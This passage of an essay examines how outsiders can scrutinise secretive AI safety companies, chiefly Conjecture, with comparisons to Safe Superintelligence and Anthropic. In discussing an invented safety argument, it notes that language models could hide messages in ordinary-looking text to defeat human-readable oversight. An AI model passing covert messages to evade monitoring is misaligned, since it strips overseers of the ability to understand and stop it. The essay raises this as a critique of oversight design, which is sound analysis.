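A small company may also close before the date arrives, and Conjecture seems not to have lasted long. To guard against this, it could have left a sealed copy of its unpublished work with another organisation, to be reviewed in a certain year or when the company closed. Its rules would have allowed this, since Conjecture let outsiders onto the access list for a secret.

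### The argument without the engineering

A company can also publish its reasons for thinking a system is safe while withholding the details needed to build it. Conjecture partly did this in its February 2023 announcement, which withheld the technical details but offered "some of our intuitions". Intuitions are hard to refute because they have no steps to check for mistakes.

An argument for a CoEm might have gone like this:

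1. Each component does one narrow task.
2. Components pass each other only short pieces of text that a person can read.
3. No component can start another without leaving a record.
4. The system runs slowly enough for people to read the records.
5. Therefore, people can always stop it before it does something they did not intend.

This version is invented and probably wrong. Two language models might pass each other a hidden message in ordinary-looking sentences, which would defeat the second step. People who can read a record may still not understand where the plan is heading. A critic could make both objections without knowing which models Conjecture used or how it trained them.

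Outsiders can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but they have to take the premises on trust. For example, only someone who has examined the system knows whether a component does just one narrow task. Reviewers with access could have confirmed the premises while everyone else looked for flaws in the reasoning, so the two methods work better together.

At a company of 20 to 40 people, the person who designed the system will often write its safety argument, and few colleagues will have both the knowledge and the time to challenge it before it goes out. Early designs also change quickly, so a careful argument may describe a system that the company has already dropped. Even so, writing a safety argument was probably the option that required the least work from Conjecture, because its announcement already contained half of what the document needed.

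### A board or funder who has seen everything

Reviewers can only advise, but a board can dismiss the chief executive and a funder can stop paying. Nobody outside Conjecture had this power over Leahy and his co-founders. Omega proposed "springing governance", under which the founders would keep their financial stake but voting control would pass to an independent board after a trigger such as total investment above a set amount or signs that AGI was imminent.

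Outsiders learn little from such a board until something goes wrong, for example when a director resigns or a funder who has seen the research refuses to pay for more.

Investors are a poor substitute for reviewers. According to Omega, venture capitalists owned about a third of Conjecture, and one of them, Nat Friedman, had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly favoured open source, which seemed at odds with the infohazard policy. Omega had also heard, from sources it could not name, that Conjecture described itself to investors as much more focused on products than it did to effective altruist funders. Marius had the opposite impression from current and former staff, who said Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction. He also thought the investors were fairly sympathetic to safety for venture capitalists. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right,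 so they cannot know what the investors meant to support.

The closest Conjecture came to an audit by funders was in August 2022, when it discussed its strategy with the FTX Future Fund's advisers. Conjecture's executives later complained that Omega had used confidential material from those talks. FTX and its fund collapsed in November 2022, so the people who had looked most closely at Conjecture no longer had that money to give or withhold. A small company with few funders can easily lose its main check this way.

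### Why size matters

Larger organisations keep secrets too, but they have more people who might object. Suppose one researcher in ten would speak up about a serious flaw in an employer's plan. A secret project of four people would have a 34% chance of including at least one such researcher, and a department of 40 would have a 98.5% chance. Conjecture's need-to-know rule split an already small staff into small groups like this, and only Leahy saw all of their work.

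Omega recommended internal peer review before publication and pointed out that Conjecture had not published any peer-reviewed articles. At a company divided in this way, a colleague must join a secret project's access list before reviewing it. The reviewer then becomes an insider, and the company has one fewer person who can review the next project as an outsider.

A young company also lacks a long track record for readers to rely on when they can't see the evidence. This hurt Conjecture when Omega compared its leaders with Christiano.

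Because Conjecture was small, its secrecy also did less harm to everyone else. If 300 people worked on alignment, its 22 employees were at most about 7% of them. A leading laboratory that keeps secrets withholds far more, and its secrecy affects systems that millions of people use.

People can also protect themselves from a small company by declining to fund or join it. This largely happened with Conjecture. Omega reported that the company had mostly failed to raise a large round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, and that its growth slowed in 2023 mainly for lack of money.

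Refusing to fund plans that cannot be inspected is a real but crude check. It denies money to good secret plans as well as bad ones, and a company can avoid it by finding investors who don't mind the secrecy. Conjecture was already having trouble with safety funders in 2022, so their refusals are weak evidence about the plan it announced in 2023.

### A company that investors trusted

Safe Superintelligence found such investors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Gross had also invested in Conjecture. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), the company has raised $7 billion and has just over 50 employees. It is not much bigger than Conjecture was but has raised about 700 times as much money.

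In July 2026, after two years, Ilya Sutskever's AI startup still had no product and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese article from August, reports that the company had no public research results and that its website had long held little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that Sutskever said the company's work focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions. Conjecture's cognitive emulation announcement was much more informative.

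Safe Superintelligence uses one of the devices, a funder with access to the secret research. Exame reported that the chipmaker Nvidia invested only after getting what the announcement called "rare access". The public can infer that Nvidia was impressed and thought the research could use about ten times as much computing power. But Nvidia sells computing power, and its approval is weak evidence that the resulting system would be safe.

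In late August, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the company, said he had early access to an unnamed model and called it the year's most important release. 机器之心 reported that scattered clues pointed to Safe Superintelligence. The model does not seem to have launched by early October. If it does launch, outsiders will finally have something to test, but the safety plan could remain just as obscure.

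Conjecture had to explain itself on public forums because it had no founder with a reputation like Sutskever's. A famous founder makes it easier to raise money for secret work but doesn't let outsiders see any more of it.

### A company that decides case by case

Anthropic has said that it does not consider any area of research safe to publish wholesale. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and it puts difficult cases through a formal infohazard review. Conjecture's rule differed mainly in that it kept research private by default and required permission to publish.

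Anthropic does not appear to have published the steps of its review, who conducts it, or how often it stops a paper. Conjecture was more open about its procedure, but Anthropic has released far more research, including its work on sparse autoencoders. METR and many others can also test Anthropic's models. Outsiders can therefore judge much of its safety research on the merits, but they know almost nothing about what the review holds back.

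The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should. Anthropic is a much larger company, and it can publish safety research while keeping its training methods private, as any business might. Conjecture could not separate the two as easily for cognitive emulation, because its safety plan was a plan for building AI.

### Did anyone else adopt the policy?

In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a policy like Conjecture's and that, as far as they knew, only one had adopted one privately. As of October 2026, there still appears to be no such public commitment. Other groups, including Anthropic, have procedures for sensitive research, but none seems to have published binding rules with disclosure levels, access lists and conditions for release. Some may have adopted such rules privately.

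Part of the explanation may be that an organisation gains little from going first. Conjecture hoped groups would talk more freely, but that can begin only when a second group joins. Until then, an organisation that publishes its rules lets critics hold it to them and gets little in return except their suggestions.
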